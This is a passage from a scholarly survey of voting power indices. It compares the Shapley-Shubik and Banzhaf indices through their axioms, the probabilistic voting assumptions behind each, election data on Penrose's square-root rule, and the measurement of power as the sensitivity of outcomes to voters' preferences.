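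The cases of two and three voters show how such a weak condition can have this effect. Under the shared axioms, no voter has more power than a dictator, whose power is 1. The total power of A and B is $2f(2)$ if both must agree, and $2 - 2f(2)$ if either can pass a proposal alone. Neither total can exceed 1, so $f(2) = 1/2$.

Now let three voters have $f(3) = y$. By working through all the rules for three voters, one finds that a single voter's power must be one of the following:

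$$0,\quad y,\quad \tfrac12 - y,\quad \tfrac12,\quad 1-2y,\quad 1-y,\quad 1.$$

Under majority rule two voters have a total of $2 - 4y$, which is at most 1 only if $y \ge 1/4$. Under unanimity they have $2y$, which must be on the list. This leaves three candidates:

- With $y = 1/4$, the index is the Banzhaf index.
- With $y = 1/3$, it is the Shapley-Shubik index. If A needs B or C, then A and B together have $\tfrac23 + \tfrac16 = \tfrac56$, which is not on the list.
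- With $y = 1/2$, every total is on the list, but nobody has any power under majority rule. Haimanko's stronger positivity, which stops the index from being zero for everyone under some rule, excludes this case.

The argument depends on keeping the set of voters fixed. If the single voter may belong to a larger body, the Shapley-Shubik index passes as well. Suppose A has $k$ votes, the $n-1$ others have one vote each, and the quota is $n$. A's Shapley-Shubik index is then $k/n$, so any fraction up to 1 is the index of some voter in some body. For example, A's index is 5/6 if A has five votes in a body of six voters.

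The axiom replaces a total with the assumption that two people's influence can be added and that the sum is still the kind of quantity one person could have. This is natural if the pair is seen as a potential bloc, but that view brings back the difficulties of mergers.

### Gains and losses

Several characterisations of the Shapley-Shubik index avoid stating a total and restrict how power changes when the rule changes.

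A single axiom distinguishes the two classical indices in *Shapley-Shubik and Banzhaf Indices Revisited*. For Shapley-Shubik, it concerns the deletion of a minimal winning coalition $S$ with $s$ members, and it requires the total loss of the members to equal the total gain of the outsiders. Each member loses one swing, of weight $p_{s-1}$, and each outsider gains one, of weight $p_s$. Therefore

$$s\, p_{s-1} = (n-s)\, p_s.$$

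This fixes the ratio of each weight to the next, which gives the Shapley-Shubik index up to a constant factor. Balancing the average loss against the average gain instead gives $p_{s-1} = p_s$, and so the Banzhaf index up to a constant factor. Further axioms set the zero and the unit of the scale.

Whether one balances totals or averages may look like a technical choice, but there is a continuum between the two. For any number $c \ge 0$, one could require

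$$(s + c)\, p_{s-1} = (n - s + c)\, p_s,$$

as if each side had $c$ extra members who share in the loss or gain. With $c = 0$ this is the balance of totals. With $c = 1$ the result is the semivalue whose $x$ has density $6x(1-x)$, and as $c$ grows the weights approach those of Banzhaf. Nothing about voting makes 0 and infinity the only reasonable values of $c$, although they do give the simplest axioms.

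Einy and Haimanko object that the balance of totals comes very close to assuming efficiency. Deleting coalitions one at a time turns any rule into unanimity of all the voters, and no deletion changes total power, so the total is the same under every rule. Their own gain-loss axiom is much weaker. It requires only that if some voter has more power under $v$ than under $w$, another voter has less, without specifying who loses or how much.

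Their proof needs the axiom only for rules under which every voter has one vote. Let $w_s$ be the rule that requires more than $s$ yes votes. By symmetry all $n$ voters have the same power under $w_s$. If this common power were greater under one quota than under another, everyone would gain from the change and nobody would lose. So it is the same under every quota. A voter is pivotal under $w_s$ when exactly $s$ others vote yes, and there are $\binom{n-1}{s}$ such swings. Hence

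$$\binom{n-1}{0} p_0 = \binom{n-1}{1} p_1 = \dots = \binom{n-1}{n-1} p_{n-1}.$$

These are the Shapley-Shubik weights times a constant, and the dummy axiom sets the constant to 1. Symmetry can be weakened to equal treatment. To show this, Einy and Haimanko average the index over all relabellings of the voters. The averaged index is symmetric, so it must be the Shapley-Shubik index. It has the same values as the original index under the rules $w_s$, so the original also equals the Shapley-Shubik index when everyone must agree.

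The axiom restricts only the direction of changes, but it excludes the case in which everyone gains. When a three-member council moves from unanimity to majority rule, each member's Banzhaf index doubles. Under unanimity most proposals fail whatever any one member does, so it is natural to say that all three gained influence. Einy and Haimanko defend the axiom by appealing to a "strife for power" in which winners imply losers, an intuition that fits the division of a prize.

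They also recount an older argument by Alvin Roth, who in 1977 treated an index as a person's utility from occupying a position under a rule. Suppose this person is indifferent between being one of $t$ voters who must all agree and entering a lottery that makes them a dictator with probability $1/t$ and a null voter otherwise. It follows that $f(t) = 1/t$. The assumption about people is explicit and concerns their attitude to the risks of bargaining. Someone more pessimistic about bargaining would prefer the lottery to the position.

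### Consistency when a voter drops out

Haimanko's 2025 paper tries to present the Shapley-Shubik index as a measure of influence, without any axiom on totals, gains or losses. For a rule $v$, let $v_{-j}$ be the rule that remains if $j$ becomes inactive, so that a coalition wins under $v_{-j}$ if it wins under $v$ without $j$'s help. If $v$ has no veto player and $T$ is the set of voters who are not null, subgame consistency on average requires

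$$\varphi_i(v) = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{j \in T} \varphi_i(v_{-j}).$$

A voter's power should equal the expected value of that power after one randomly chosen voter drops out. In the majority council of A, B and C, the remaining two voters must agree whichever voter drops out. C's power is 1/2 if A or B drops out and 0 if C does, which averages 1/3. This is C's Shapley-Shubik index, whereas C's Banzhaf index is 1/2.

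The condition determines $f$ step by step. Consider the rule under which any one of $m$ voters can pass a proposal, and let $g(m)$ be each voter's power. If one of them drops out, the same kind of rule remains for the other $m-1$, so

$$g(m) = \frac{m-1}{m}\, g(m-1),$$

and since $g(1) = 1$, we get $g(m) = 1/m$. A voter is pivotal here if all the others vote no, so $g(m)$ is the average of $(1-x)^{m-1}$. It follows that $1-x$ is uniform, and so is $x$.

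Haimanko's theorem assumes much less than this. It uses only transfer, the dummy axiom and "occasional" consistency, without symmetry or positivity. Occasional consistency means that for every set $T$ of at least two voters and every $i$ in $T$, the equation holds for at least one suitable rule, which may differ between voters. The proof is by induction on the number $m$ of voters who are not null. Every $v_{-j}$ has fewer than $m$ such voters, so by the induction hypothesis the index agrees with Shapley-Shubik there. The consistency equation then gives the Shapley-Shubik value for $i$ under the chosen rule. By transfer, this value is a sum of powers in unanimity games. Only the power in the unanimity game on $T$ is unknown, so one can solve for it.

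A rule is suitable for the last step only if the unknown term does not cancel out. For four voters with minimal winning coalitions AB, BC and CD, it does cancel, because the unanimity game on ABCD appears once with a minus sign, from AB and CD, and once with a plus sign, from all three coalitions. Consistency under this rule would therefore give no information about $f(4)$.

The axiom is less neutral than it looks, because its result depends heavily on including in the average the case where $i$ drops out and has no power. If one averages only over the other voters, the rule where any one of $m$ voters is enough to pass a proposal gives $g(m) = g(m-1) = 1$. Then $x$ is always 0, and the result is the dictatorial index. Haimanko's random dropout is coherent and includes $i$ for good reason, but leaving $i$ in place is more natural for measuring how robust $i$'s influence is to the absence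 of colleagues.

The Banzhaf index also has an equally natural consistency condition. For any other voter $j$, $i$'s power is the average of its power if $j$ is certain to vote yes and its power if $j$ is certain to vote no. If a motion needs both A and B to vote yes, A decides the outcome when B votes yes and has no power when B votes no, so $f(2) = 1/2$. If the motion also needs a third voter C, A's power is 1/2 when C votes yes and 0 when C votes no, so $f(3) = 1/4$. This condition gives yes and no the same weight, whereas Haimanko counts an inactive voter as a no.

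### Adding a second chamber

Felsenthal, Machover and William Zwicker proposed the bicameral postulate in 1998. Under this postulate, if a chamber that used to decide alone now also needs the approval of a second chamber with no members in common, everyone in the first chamber may lose power, but the ratio of any two members' powers should stay the same.

Take a chamber with members A, B and C in which A needs B or C, then add a second chamber with the single member D.

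| | A | B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf, without D | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3 |
| Banzhaf, with D | 3/8 | 1/8 | 3 |
| Shapley-Shubik, without D | 2/3 | 1/6 | 4 |
| Shapley-Shubik, with D | 5/12 | 1/12 | 5 |

Each additional one-member chamber raises the Shapley-Shubik ratio by 1. *Representation-Compatible Power Indices* (2015) applies the same example to the indices it studies, which also violate the postulate. It calls the postulate's special case for a one-member chamber the added blocker postulate. Abizadeh and Vetta likewise find that the Banzhaf index satisfies the added blocker postulate and the Shapley-Shubik index does not, though the Banzhaf index violates four other postulates they propose for veto players.

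The ratio changes because, under Shapley-Shubik, one vote is evidence about another. A or B can now swing the outcome only if D votes yes. D's yes vote suggests that the proposal is popular, so B and C are more likely to vote yes too. This helps A, who needs at least one of them to vote yes, and hurts B, who matters only when C votes no.

#### What the postulate implies for semivalues

The following derivation assumes that only null voters have zero power, since the ratios may otherwise be undefined. This rules out distributions in which $x$ is always 0 or 1. Given $x$, A is pivotal in the first chamber with probability $2x - x^2$ and B with probability $x - x^2$. Adding D multiplies both probabilities by $x$. After averaging over $x$, the postulate requires

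$$\frac{2f(2) - f(3)}{f(2) - f(3)} = \frac{2f(3) - f(4)}{f(3) - f(4)},$$

which simplifies to $f(2)\,f(4) = f(3)^2$. For Shapley-Shubik the left side is 1/8 and the right side is 1/9. For the averages of $x$, $x^2$ and $x^3$, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality implies that the left side is never smaller than the right, and that they are equal only if $x$ has a single possible value $c$ apart from 0.

A second rule excludes the 0. Let A win alone, and let B and C win together. A is pivotal with probability $1 - x^2$ and B with probability $x - x^2$. If $x$ equals $c$ with probability $q$ and 0 otherwise, the ratio of A's power to B's is

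$$\frac{1 - qc^2}{q(c - c^2)} \ \text{ without D, and } \ \frac{1 - c^2}{c - c^2} \ \text{ with D.}$$

These are equal only if $q = 1$, so $x$ is always $c$, the votes are independent, and $f(t) = c^{t-1}$. Conversely, every index of this kind satisfies the full postulate, because the votes in the second chamber are independent of those in the first and its approval therefore multiplies everyone's power by the same probability.

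The postulate does not determine $c$. With $x$ always 0.9, A has eleven times as much power as B in the example, both with and without D. Self-duality, which requires the index to treat yes and no equally, gives $x$ and $1-x$ the same distribution, so $c = 1/2$. Among semivalues, the added blocker postulate and self-duality together therefore characterise the Banzhaf index.

#### Published relatives

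The published results closest to this derivation concern delegation and voting in tiers. *Characterization of binomial semivalues through delegation games* (Amer and Giménez, 2007) gives axioms that characterise each index with a fixed $x$.

In *Compound voting and the Banzhaf index* (2005), Dubey, Einy and Haimanko consider voters who choose delegates, who then vote in a council. Their composition axiom requires a voter's power to equal the voter's power in choosing the delegate times the delegate's power in the council. The Banzhaf index is the only index that satisfies this axiom together with transfer and positivity.

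Suppose a council of three delegates decides by majority. One delegate represents a group of three voters who also decide by majority, and each of the others represents one voter. A voter in the group is pivotal if the other two in the group disagree and the other two delegates disagree. This happens in four of the sixteen ways the other four voters can vote, so the voter's Banzhaf index is 1/4. That equals the voter's index within the group, 1/2, times the delegate's index in the council, also 1/2. The voter's Shapley-Shubik index is 2/15, but the corresponding product is 1/3 times 1/3, or 1/9.

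The Banzhaf index has this product property only if each group is as likely to choose yes as no, as under majority rule with an odd number of voters. *Composition independence in compound games* weakens the axiom to require only that a voter's power not depend on the rules used in other groups. The weaker axiom, combined with the four axioms shared by all semivalues and a mild condition related to efficiency, again leads to the Banzhaf index.

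### Are the axioms free of assumptions about voters?

None of these axioms involves probabilities, which is part of their appeal. But given the shared axioms, each is equivalent to a statement about how the other voters vote.

| Axiom | Condition | Equivalent assumption about the other voters |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | $f(t) = 1/t$ | Any number of yes votes is as likely as any other |
| Gain-loss | $\binom{n-1}{s} p_s$ is the same for all $s$ | The same |
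| Total swings | $f(t) = 1/2^{t-1}$ | Any pattern of votes is as likely as any other |
| Merging two voters | $p_s = p_{s+1}$ | Each vote is a fair coin toss, whatever the rest do |
| Bicameral postulate | $f(t) = c^{t-1}$ | One person's vote is no evidence about another's |

The last row is the easiest to dispute. Anyone who believes that some proposals are more popular than others will expect D's approval to favour A, and will not want the ratio of A's power to B's to stay fixed. Calling the postulate a consistency requirement does not answer their objection, which is to independence.

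An axiom about counting coalitions can also contain an assumption about how likely they are. *A new axiomatization of the Banzhaf semivalue* (Ruiz and Albizuri Irigoyen, 2001) combines transfer and the dummy axiom with an axiom about indirect voting and the requirement that voters who belong to more winning coalitions have more power. Under a given voting rule, a voter's number of swings is twice the number of winning coalitions they belong to, minus the total number of winning coalitions. So this requirement already ranks the voters by their Banzhaf indices. This ranking is good if all coalitions are equally likely, but if very lopsided votes are common, a voter who belongs to only a few large winning coalitions may matter more often than a higher-ranked voter.

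Defenders of the Shapley-Shubik index can reply that they accept a total of 1 because there is a prize to divide, and that the uniform $x$ then follows from the mathematics and is not a belief about how people vote. This is a fair defence of efficiency. But Dubey's theorem also needs transfer, which is hard to defend for shares of a prize, because losing a partner should reduce a voter's share more when the voter has no other partner. If power is influence over the outcome, transfer is plausible but the fixed total is not.

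## Choosing a distribution: arguments and consequences

Given the shared axioms, choosing between the classical indices means choosing how likely the various patterns of votes are. In a large body this choice can matter enormously. Suppose 101 voters decide by simple majority, so that a voter is pivotal when the other 100 split fifty-fifty. If everyone tosses a fair coin, this happens with probability $\binom{100}{50}/2^{100}$, or about 0.080. If everyone votes yes with probability 0.6, the probability is only about 0.010, because the others now typically cast about 60 yes votes. Under the Shapley-Shubik model, any number of yes votes from 0 to 100 is equally likely, so the probability is 1/101. The gaps widen with the size of the electorate:

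| Common probability $x$ of voting yes | 101 voters | 1,000,001 voters |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1/2 (Banzhaf) | 0.080 | 0.0008 |
| Normal, mean 0.5, standard deviation 0.05 | 0.056 | 0.000008 |
| Always 0.6 | 0.010 | less than $10^{-8000}$ |
| Uniform (Shapley-Shubik) | 0.0099 | 0.000001 |

In a large electorate the share of yes votes is close to $x$. If $x$ varies smoothly, a voter's probability of being pivotal is therefore roughly the density of $x$ at 1/2, divided by the number of voters. If $x$ is always exactly 1/2, the probability falls more slowly, in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of voters.

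The case for majority rule can depend on the choice of distribution. Sher (2018), in *Freedom and Voting Power*, compares majority rule with a random dictatorship, in which a lottery picks one voter to decide alone. Each of $n$ voters then decides the outcome with probability $1/n$, however people vote. If voters choose by independent fair coin flips, majority rule gives everyone a higher chance of being decisive, so Sher calls the lottery an inefficient way to allocate control. If voters instead vote yes independently with a common probability $x$, drawn uniformly from $[0,1]$, and their number is odd, each voter's chance of being decisive is the same under both rules.

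### A reversal in the Canadian constitution

The distribution can also change which of two voters has more power. In Straffin's two-chamber rule, A's chamber (A, B, C and D) needs two yes votes. F's chamber needs three of its five votes, and E holds two of the five. The Banzhaf index ranks A above F, and the Shapley-Shubik index reverses this order.

Fixing $x$ shows why. A is pivotal if exactly one of B, C and D votes yes and the second chamber approves, which has probability $3x^3(1-x)^2(3-2x)$. F is pivotal with probability $x^3(1-x)(6-8x+3x^2)$.

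| $x$ | A | F |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.095 | 0.073 |
| 0.5 | 0.188 | 0.172 |
| 0.7 | 0.148 | 0.192 |
| 0.9 | 0.026 | 0.090 |

A is ahead when $x$ is below about 0.57. The first chamber needs half of its votes and the second needs three fifths, so a popular proposal is almost sure to pass the first chamber without A's help. F is ahead when the results are averaged over all values of $x$.

Straffin took the rule from the Victoria scheme, a 1971 proposal for amending the Canadian constitution. An amendment would have needed Ontario, Quebec, two of the four Atlantic provinces, and in the west either British Columbia with at least one prairie province or all three prairie provinces. Leaving out Ontario and Quebec gives the two-chamber rule. In Straffin's figures, which *Discrepancies among TU Games Solutions* (Merlin, Valognes and Pai, 2004) reproduces, an Atlantic province has 5.94 per cent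 of total Banzhaf power and a prairie province 5.45 per cent, but their Shapley-Shubik indices are 2.98 and 4.17 per cent. Prince Edward Island, with half a per cent of the population, is therefore slightly more powerful than Alberta on the Banzhaf index and a good deal less powerful on the Shapley-Shubik index.

Merlin and his co-authors also generated composite voting rules at random and found that the two indices disagree more often as the number of players grows.

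### What ignorance implies

One way to choose a distribution is the principle of insufficient reason, which says we should treat possibilities as equally likely if we have no reason to think one more likely than another. Since we know nothing about the voters, we treat all patterns of votes as equally likely, which gives the Banzhaf index.

The weak step is choosing what to count as a possibility. Three voters can vote in eight patterns, and if these are equally likely, a split vote has probability 3/4. If instead the number of yes votes is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3, a split vote has probability 1/2. *A probabilistic synopsis of binary decision rules* (Ruff and Pukelsheim, 2010) describes the Shapley-Shubik model as using uniform distributions in two stages. One can first draw the number of yes votes and then a pattern with that number, so this model applies the same principle of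 equal probability as the model with eight equally likely patterns.

The two distributions differ in what one vote reveals about another. Suppose 99 of 100 votes are in and all are yes. With fair coins, the last vote is still equally likely to be yes or no, but with a uniform $x$ it is yes with probability 100/101. Someone who started out knowing nothing about the proposal would surely learn something from 99 yes votes, so the uniform $x$ seems to describe ignorance better.

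The economist Dennis Leech defends the fair coins without appealing to the principle. He argues that each voter has the right to choose how to vote, so every combination of choices counts, and no claim about likelihood is necessary. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, answer that counting all voters equally does not require counting all combinations equally. A model can treat the voters alike and still make their votes correlated, as the uniform $x$ does. Leech's argument is a good reason to include every combination, but it does not determine how much weight each should have.

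A second argument appeals to the veil of ignorance, the philosopher John Rawls's idea that people should choose basic institutions as if they did not know their own place in them. Felsenthal and Machover (2000), in *Myths and Meanings of Voting Power*, apply it to the Council of Ministers of the European Union. Governments, their policies and their alliances change, so it would be wrong to build a constitution around who agrees with whom today. This is persuasive, but the conclusion that votes are independent needs a further premise, because not knowing how votes are related does not imply that they are unrelated.

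Felsenthal and Machover offer some support for that premise. Suppose each voter's ideal policy is a point drawn independently and uniformly at random from a circle, and each voter supports a proposal if it is closer to this point than the status quo is. Whatever the proposal and status quo, exactly half the circle is closer to the proposal, so each voter independently votes yes with probability 1/2.

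But this depends on the circle. Suppose the ideal points lie on a line from 0 to 1, with the proposal at 0.1 and the status quo at 0.3. Only voters below 0.2 vote yes, so $x$ is 0.2. If the proposal and the status quo are also random, $x$ varies from case to case, with a density that peaks at 1/2. The probability of being pivotal in a three-member council is then 5/12, halfway between the two classical values. Felsenthal and Machover would rule out the line because its centre differs from its ends, which already favours some policies over others. They add that a left-right scale generally does not suit the Council. Yet people routinely use such a scale in national politics, and it is hard to see why a circle should be the neutral choice.

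Designers behind the veil of ignorance could also be allowed to know more. Kurz, Maaser and colleagues (2014) point out in *Mostly Sunny* that if nobody can redraw the boundaries between constituencies, there is usually a reason, such as language, religion or regional identity. People within a constituency are then more alike than people in different ones. Kurz and his co-authors want designers to take that correlation into account.

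### Independence and homogeneity

In 1977 Straffin proposed two alternative assumptions about voters instead of asking what ignorance implies. Each voter has some probability of voting yes on a proposal. Under the independence assumption, each voter's probability is a separate random draw from the uniform distribution on $[0,1]$, which gives the Banzhaf index. Under the homogeneity assumption, all voters share a single draw, which is the Shapley-Shubik model.

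The independence assumption is stronger than necessary. In the three-member council, A is pivotal with probability $p_B(1-p_C) + p_C(1-p_B)$. If $p_B$ and $p_C$ are drawn independently, only their means matter, so any distributions with mean 1/2 give the same result. The Shapley-Shubik index, however, needs the uniform distribution. Leech's *Power Indices And Probabilistic Voting Assumptions* therefore describes it as requiring the stronger conditions.

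Homogeneity assumes that voters judge proposals by a common standard, so that some proposals appeal to everyone more than others do, and that all degrees of appeal are equally common. The second assumption is much harder to believe, because people rarely put forward proposals that nearly everyone opposes.

Shapley and Shubik did not rely heavily on a model of this kind either. In their 1954 article, they describe the keenest supporters joining first, in a passage quoted in Straffin's chapter *The Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf power indices as probabilities* (1988). But Felsenthal and Machover note that they also call the orderings "just a convenient conceptual device".

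Under Straffin's assumptions, the choice of index depends on how the members of a voting body form their preferences. If Canadian provinces judged amendments by a shared idea of the national interest, the Shapley-Shubik index would be appropriate, and Alberta would have more power than Prince Edward Island. If each province considered only its own interests, and these were unrelated to the other provinces' interests, the Banzhaf index would be appropriate. Most bodies fall between these two cases, so neither index is quite right for them.

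### Influence and prizes

Felsenthal and Machover think the two indices measure different things, one influence (I-power) and the other shares of a prize (P-power). Under I-power, members vote on the merits of each proposal without making deals, and the result affects everyone, including those who voted against it. Under P-power, only the winners receive the prize, so members bargain and make binding agreements. Such bargaining makes no sense under a secret ballot, because nobody could tell who had earned a share.

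The two notions also need different justifications. In Felsenthal and Machover's view, the fair-coin model is enough to justify the Banzhaf index as a measure of influence, and axioms add nothing. They reject the random orderings behind the Shapley-Shubik index as a model of how coalitions form, and think that only the appeal of axioms like Shapley's or Young's can justify that index.

In 1999 the political scientists Geoffrey Garrett and George Tsebelis used the Banzhaf shares of four Mediterranean countries in the fifteen-member Council to argue against power indices. The four shares add up to 0.322, but if the countries voted as a bloc, its share would be only 0.247. They objected that no country would join a bloc that loses power. Felsenthal and Machover replied that this would be a good objection if the numbers were shares of a prize. As a measure of influence, the undivided Banzhaf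 index is the relevant one, and it is 0.355 for the bloc, while the four separate indices add up to 0.325. The bloc's share falls because other members gain influence too, which need not matter to the bloc.

*Mostly Sunny* calls the distinction between influence and shares of a prize "fuzzy at best" and a misleading way to classify indices. The Banzhaf index captures shares of a prize in some situations, and the Shapley-Shubik index captures influence in others. Under Straffin's homogeneity assumption, for example, the Shapley-Shubik index is the probability that a voter's vote decides the outcome. The article also cites laboratory experiments in which people divided a sum of money by weighted voting and both indices described power well.

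Even if the distinction between I-power (power as influence) and P-power is sharp, it does not lead to the Banzhaf index. A voter's influence is the probability that their vote matters, which can be calculated under any distribution. Felsenthal and Machover point out that all serious attempts to formalise I-power have ended at the Banzhaf index or a generalisation of it. But Penrose, Banzhaf, Rae and Coleman all began by giving every pattern of votes the same weight, so it is not surprising that they reached similar results.

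### Testing the fair coins against elections

The strongest practical claim based on fair coins is Penrose's square-root rule for two-stage voting, where constituencies of different sizes each send a delegate to a council. A citizen's power is the probability of deciding the constituency's vote times the probability that the constituency decides the council's vote. With fair coins, the first probability is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$ in a constituency of $n$ voters. To give all citizens equal power, the council's rule must therefore make each delegate's Banzhaf index proportional to $\sqrt{n}$. Penrose concluded that a nation of 400 million should have ten times as many votes in an international assembly as a nation of 4 million.

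If the first probability is proportional to $1/n$, as it is when $x$ varies, the larger nation should have a hundred times as many. The choice between the two rules therefore depends on how often elections are close. If voters behave like fair coins, the percentage margin between the parties shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as electorates grow, but if $x$ varies, the margin hardly depends on the size of the electorate.

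Gelman and his co-authors tested this with the results of US presidential elections in every state from 1960 to 2000. They fitted a curve of the form $cn^\alpha$ to the margins, where $\alpha$ would be $-0.5$ if voters tossed fair coins and $0$ if margins were unrelated to size. The best fit was $-0.16$. The exponent was also closer to $0$ than to $-0.5$ for US state legislatures, the House of Representatives from 1896 to 1992, the Senate, and national elections in Europe from 1950 to 1998. Their overall estimate was about $-0.1$, which makes the probability of a decisive vote proportional to $n^{-0.9}$. The fair weights would then be proportional to $n^{0.9}$, and Penrose's larger nation would get 63 times as many votes as the smaller one.

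They attribute the failure of the square-root rule to local, regional and national swings in opinion, and checked this explanation with a simulation. Using presidential votes by congressional district, they removed the national swing in each year and then shuffled the districts at random into artificial states, which removed the state and regional patterns too. The best-fitting exponent was now $-0.494$, close to the rule's $-0.5$. So the statistical reasoning behind the square-root rule is sound, but it assumes that people vote independently, and the votes of people who live near each other are correlated.

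This does not vindicate the Shapley-Shubik index, because any smoothly varying $x$ makes the probability of a decisive vote fall as $1/n$. A uniform $x$ would also make a 95 per cent landslide as common as a close race. The data come from mass elections, so they are weak evidence of how fifteen ministers vote in a council.

Defenders of the fair-coin model reply that an a priori measure judges a rule, not the people who use it. Felsenthal and Machover treat a priori power as a benchmark, which election results cannot refute but on which one can superimpose the actual pattern of preferences to study actual power. Sher calls the fair-coin model a "normative distribution" for much the same reason, while admitting that its assumptions never hold in practice.

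Gelman and his co-authors accept a priori rules, noting that nobody wants to give Utah extra electoral votes just because it is far from the political centre. But they distinguish temporary alignments like Utah's from regularities that appear in every electoral system they examined, and they think a constitution should not ignore those regularities.

The benchmark defence does not justify the square-root rule, even if it has merit for designing a new council. The rule is advice about real electorates, and it depends on how the chance of a tie falls as the electorate grows. Napel says that the strength of the case for the rule depends on how far one believes, or chooses to believe, that votes are independent and evenly balanced. Anyone who chooses to believe this against the evidence should justify that choice to voters in large countries.

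### The distribution as a second input

Laruelle and Valenciano (2005), in *Assessing success and decisiveness in voting situations*, make the distribution explicit. They describe a vote by two separate inputs, the voting rule $v$ and a probability $p(S)$ for each set $S$ of yes voters. Any distribution is allowed, including asymmetric ones. Voter $i$ is decisive if pivotal, and successful if the outcome is the one they voted for:

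$$\Phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \big[p(S) + p(S \cup \{i\})\big]\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big],$$

$$\Omega_i = \sum_{S \ni i} p(S)\,v(S) + \sum_{S \not\ni i} p(S)\,\big[1 - v(S)\big].$$

A decisive voter always gets the outcome they voted for, so the probability of success is the probability of being decisive plus the probability of getting that outcome without being decisive. Brian Barry called the second probability luck.

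When every voter tosses an independent fair coin, $\Omega_i = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\Phi_i$, because a voter who is not decisive is on the winning side half the time. Many writers have therefore treated success and decisiveness as one concept. *Success versus decisiveness* (2004) proves that the equation holds for every voter under every rule only if all patterns of votes are equally likely. The proof first shows that if the equation holds both for the rule that requires a yes from everyone and for the rule that requires a yes from everyone except $i$, then $i$ must vote no half the time, and a unanimous yes must be as likely as a vote in which only $i$ says no. It then works down to smaller and smaller groups of yes voters.

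Coleman's measures also fit the framework. His power to prevent action is the probability that a voter is decisive given that the proposal passes, and his power to initiate action is the probability that the voter is decisive given that the proposal fails. Coleman assumed that voters vote independently and are equally likely to vote yes or no, but the definitions make sense for any distribution. The table compares majority and unanimity in a council of three.

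| | Majority, fair coins | Unanimity, fair coins | Majority, uniform $x$ | Unanimity, uniform $x$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal passes | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Success | 3/4 | 5/8 | 5/6 | 3/4 |
| Decisiveness | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Power to prevent | 1/2 | 1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Power to initiate | 1/2 | 1/7 | 1/3 | 1/9 |

With fair coins, moving from majority to unanimity halves each member's decisiveness. This combines two opposite changes in Coleman's measures, since each member gains a veto but finds it much harder to get anything passed. The table also shows that, under majority rule, replacing the fair coins with a uniform $x$ makes members less decisive but more successful, because they agree more often.

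Ruff and Pukelsheim note that the Banzhaf index is the harmonic mean of Coleman's two measures. For unanimity among three voters this is $2/(1+7) = 1/4$. The relation extends to any distribution under which a vote in which the voter is decisive is as likely to pass as to fail. Unanimity with a uniform $x$ does not meet this condition, and the harmonic mean is 1/5 while the probability of being decisive is 1/3.

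Success also depends on which way a member votes. Under unanimity with fair coins, a member who votes no always succeeds, while one who votes yes succeeds a quarter of the time. The chance of being decisive is 1/4 in both cases, so the Banzhaf index does not reflect this difference. *Success versus decisiveness* applies the distinction between success and decisiveness to three rules proposed for the EU Council, where member states worry about having to accept proposals they oppose, and shows that the two measures can lead to different conclusions about the rules. Freixas Bosch and Pons Vallès, in *Similarities and differences between success and decisiveness*, give necessary and sufficient conditions for the two measures to rank voters in the same order.

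Keeping the voting rule and the distribution separate does not determine which distribution to use. *Success versus decisiveness* still regards equally likely voting patterns as the most natural choice for normative purposes. But the separation lets one vary one input at a time and ask whether that is realistic. Sher, who also works with a rule and a distribution, points out that one can calculate how power changes when both the rule and people's behaviour change in a given way. To calculate the effect of changing the rule alone, one also needs a theory of how voters will respond. The transfer axiom builds in the simplest such theory, that they do not respond at all.

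## Power as the sensitivity of outcomes to preferences

Laruelle and Valenciano call a voter decisive if the opposite vote would have changed the outcome. The same comparison makes sense when a committee sets a budget or picks a candidate, or when its members bargain over a proposal before voting. *Power Measurement as Sensitivity Analysis* (Napel and Widgrén, 2003) made it the basis of a general theory of power.

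They begin with a single situation, in which every voter has particular preferences and the decision procedure leads to a particular outcome. Change one voter's preferences, leave everyone else's alone, and work out the new outcome, which Napel and Widgrén call the shadow outcome. The difference between the two outcomes is the voter's power in that situation, or ex post power. Power in general, or ex ante power, is the average over all situations that might arise. If $\lambda$ stands for the preferences of all voters and $D_i(\lambda)$ for the difference that voter $i$ makes, then

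$$\mu_i = E\big[D_i(\lambda)\big],$$

where the average requires a probability distribution over preferences.

Suppose three voters choose a tax rate between 0 and 1 by majority, and each wants a rate as close as possible to their own ideal. The outcome is the middle ideal, because a majority prefers it to every other rate. If voter 1 has the middle ideal, a small change in it moves the outcome by the same amount, so voter 1's ex post power is 1. If voter 1's ideal is the highest or the lowest, a small change in it doesn't change the outcome, so the ex post power is 0. When the ideals are independent draws from one continuous distribution, each voter has the middle ideal with probability 1/3, so each voter's ex ante power is 1/3, whether ideals cluster in the centre or at the ends. Each voter's Shapley-Shubik index is also 1/3, since the voter with the middle ideal is pivotal when the voters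 line up from the lowest ideal to the highest.

The result depends on measuring power by the effect of small changes in a voter's ideal. If voter 1's ideal could move anywhere, the outcome could be any rate between the other two voters' ideals, and the distance between those ideals could serve as the measure of voter 1's power. For uniformly distributed ideals this distance averages 1/3, so the two measures agree. For the density $6x(1-x)$, which puts more weight on middling ideals, it averages 9/35, or about 0.26, while the measure based on small changes stays at 1/3.

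The framework also covers procedures that involve more than a vote. Suppose an agenda setter makes one take-it-or-leave-it proposal between 0 and 1, and the status quo of 0 remains unless four of five voters accept it. A voter accepts any proposal up to twice their ideal point, since such a proposal is at least as close to that point as 0 is. The voter with the second-lowest ideal point therefore determines the highest proposal that can pass.

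If the setter's own ideal would pass, the setter proposes it, and the outcome moves one for one with that ideal. Otherwise the setter proposes twice the voters' second-lowest ideal, and the outcome moves twice as far as that voter's ideal does. When all six ideals are independent and uniform, the setter's ideal passes with probability 5/8, so the setter's power is 0.625. Each voter's power is $2 \times \tfrac38 \times \tfrac15 = 0.15$, less than a quarter of the setter's.

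### The classical indices as special cases

Now suppose the only outcomes are 0, where a proposal fails, and 1, where it passes, and everyone votes for the outcome they prefer. Reversing a voter's preference changes the outcome by 1 if the voter is pivotal and by 0 otherwise, so ex ante power is the probability of being pivotal. This probability equals the Banzhaf index if all patterns of votes are equally likely. It equals the Shapley-Shubik index if every number of yes votes from 0 to $n$ is equally likely and all patterns with the same number of yes votes are equally likely.

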